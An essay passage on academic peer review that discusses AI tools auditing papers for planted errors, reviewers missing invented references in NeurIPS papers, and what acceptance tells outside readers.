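Finding technical errors requires checking each step, which referees often don't do. The NeurIPS review form lets reviewers declare that they are "fairly confident" but did not check the mathematics carefully. AI could make this less of a problem for both forums and peer review. Bianchi and colleagues' program costs less than 50 cents a paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 77% and 81% of the errors researchers had planted in machine-learning papers. Someone still has to check the results, since about one in six of the mistakes Bianchi's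 program reported in the hand-checked papers wasn't real.

Journals should have a bigger advantage in catching missed literature, but only if the editor finds the right referee. NeurIPS had to find reviewers for 21,575 submissions in 2025, and some of those reviewers did not even notice references to works that don't exist. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found invented references in at least 53 accepted papers, as Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026). According to The Decoder, the company checked 4,841 papers, so about 1% had the problem. The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports the same problem in nearly 300 papers from three conferences on language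 processing.

Peer review is most clearly useful to outsiders, who can't judge the argument for themselves. Thorstad thought most scholars would neither read nor answer work that had avoided the usual process, however good it was. When NeurIPS accepts a paper, outsiders at least know that several assigned reviewers looked at it and that the committee found no reason to reject it. They still can't be sure that the paper is correct, or that a second committee would have accepted it.
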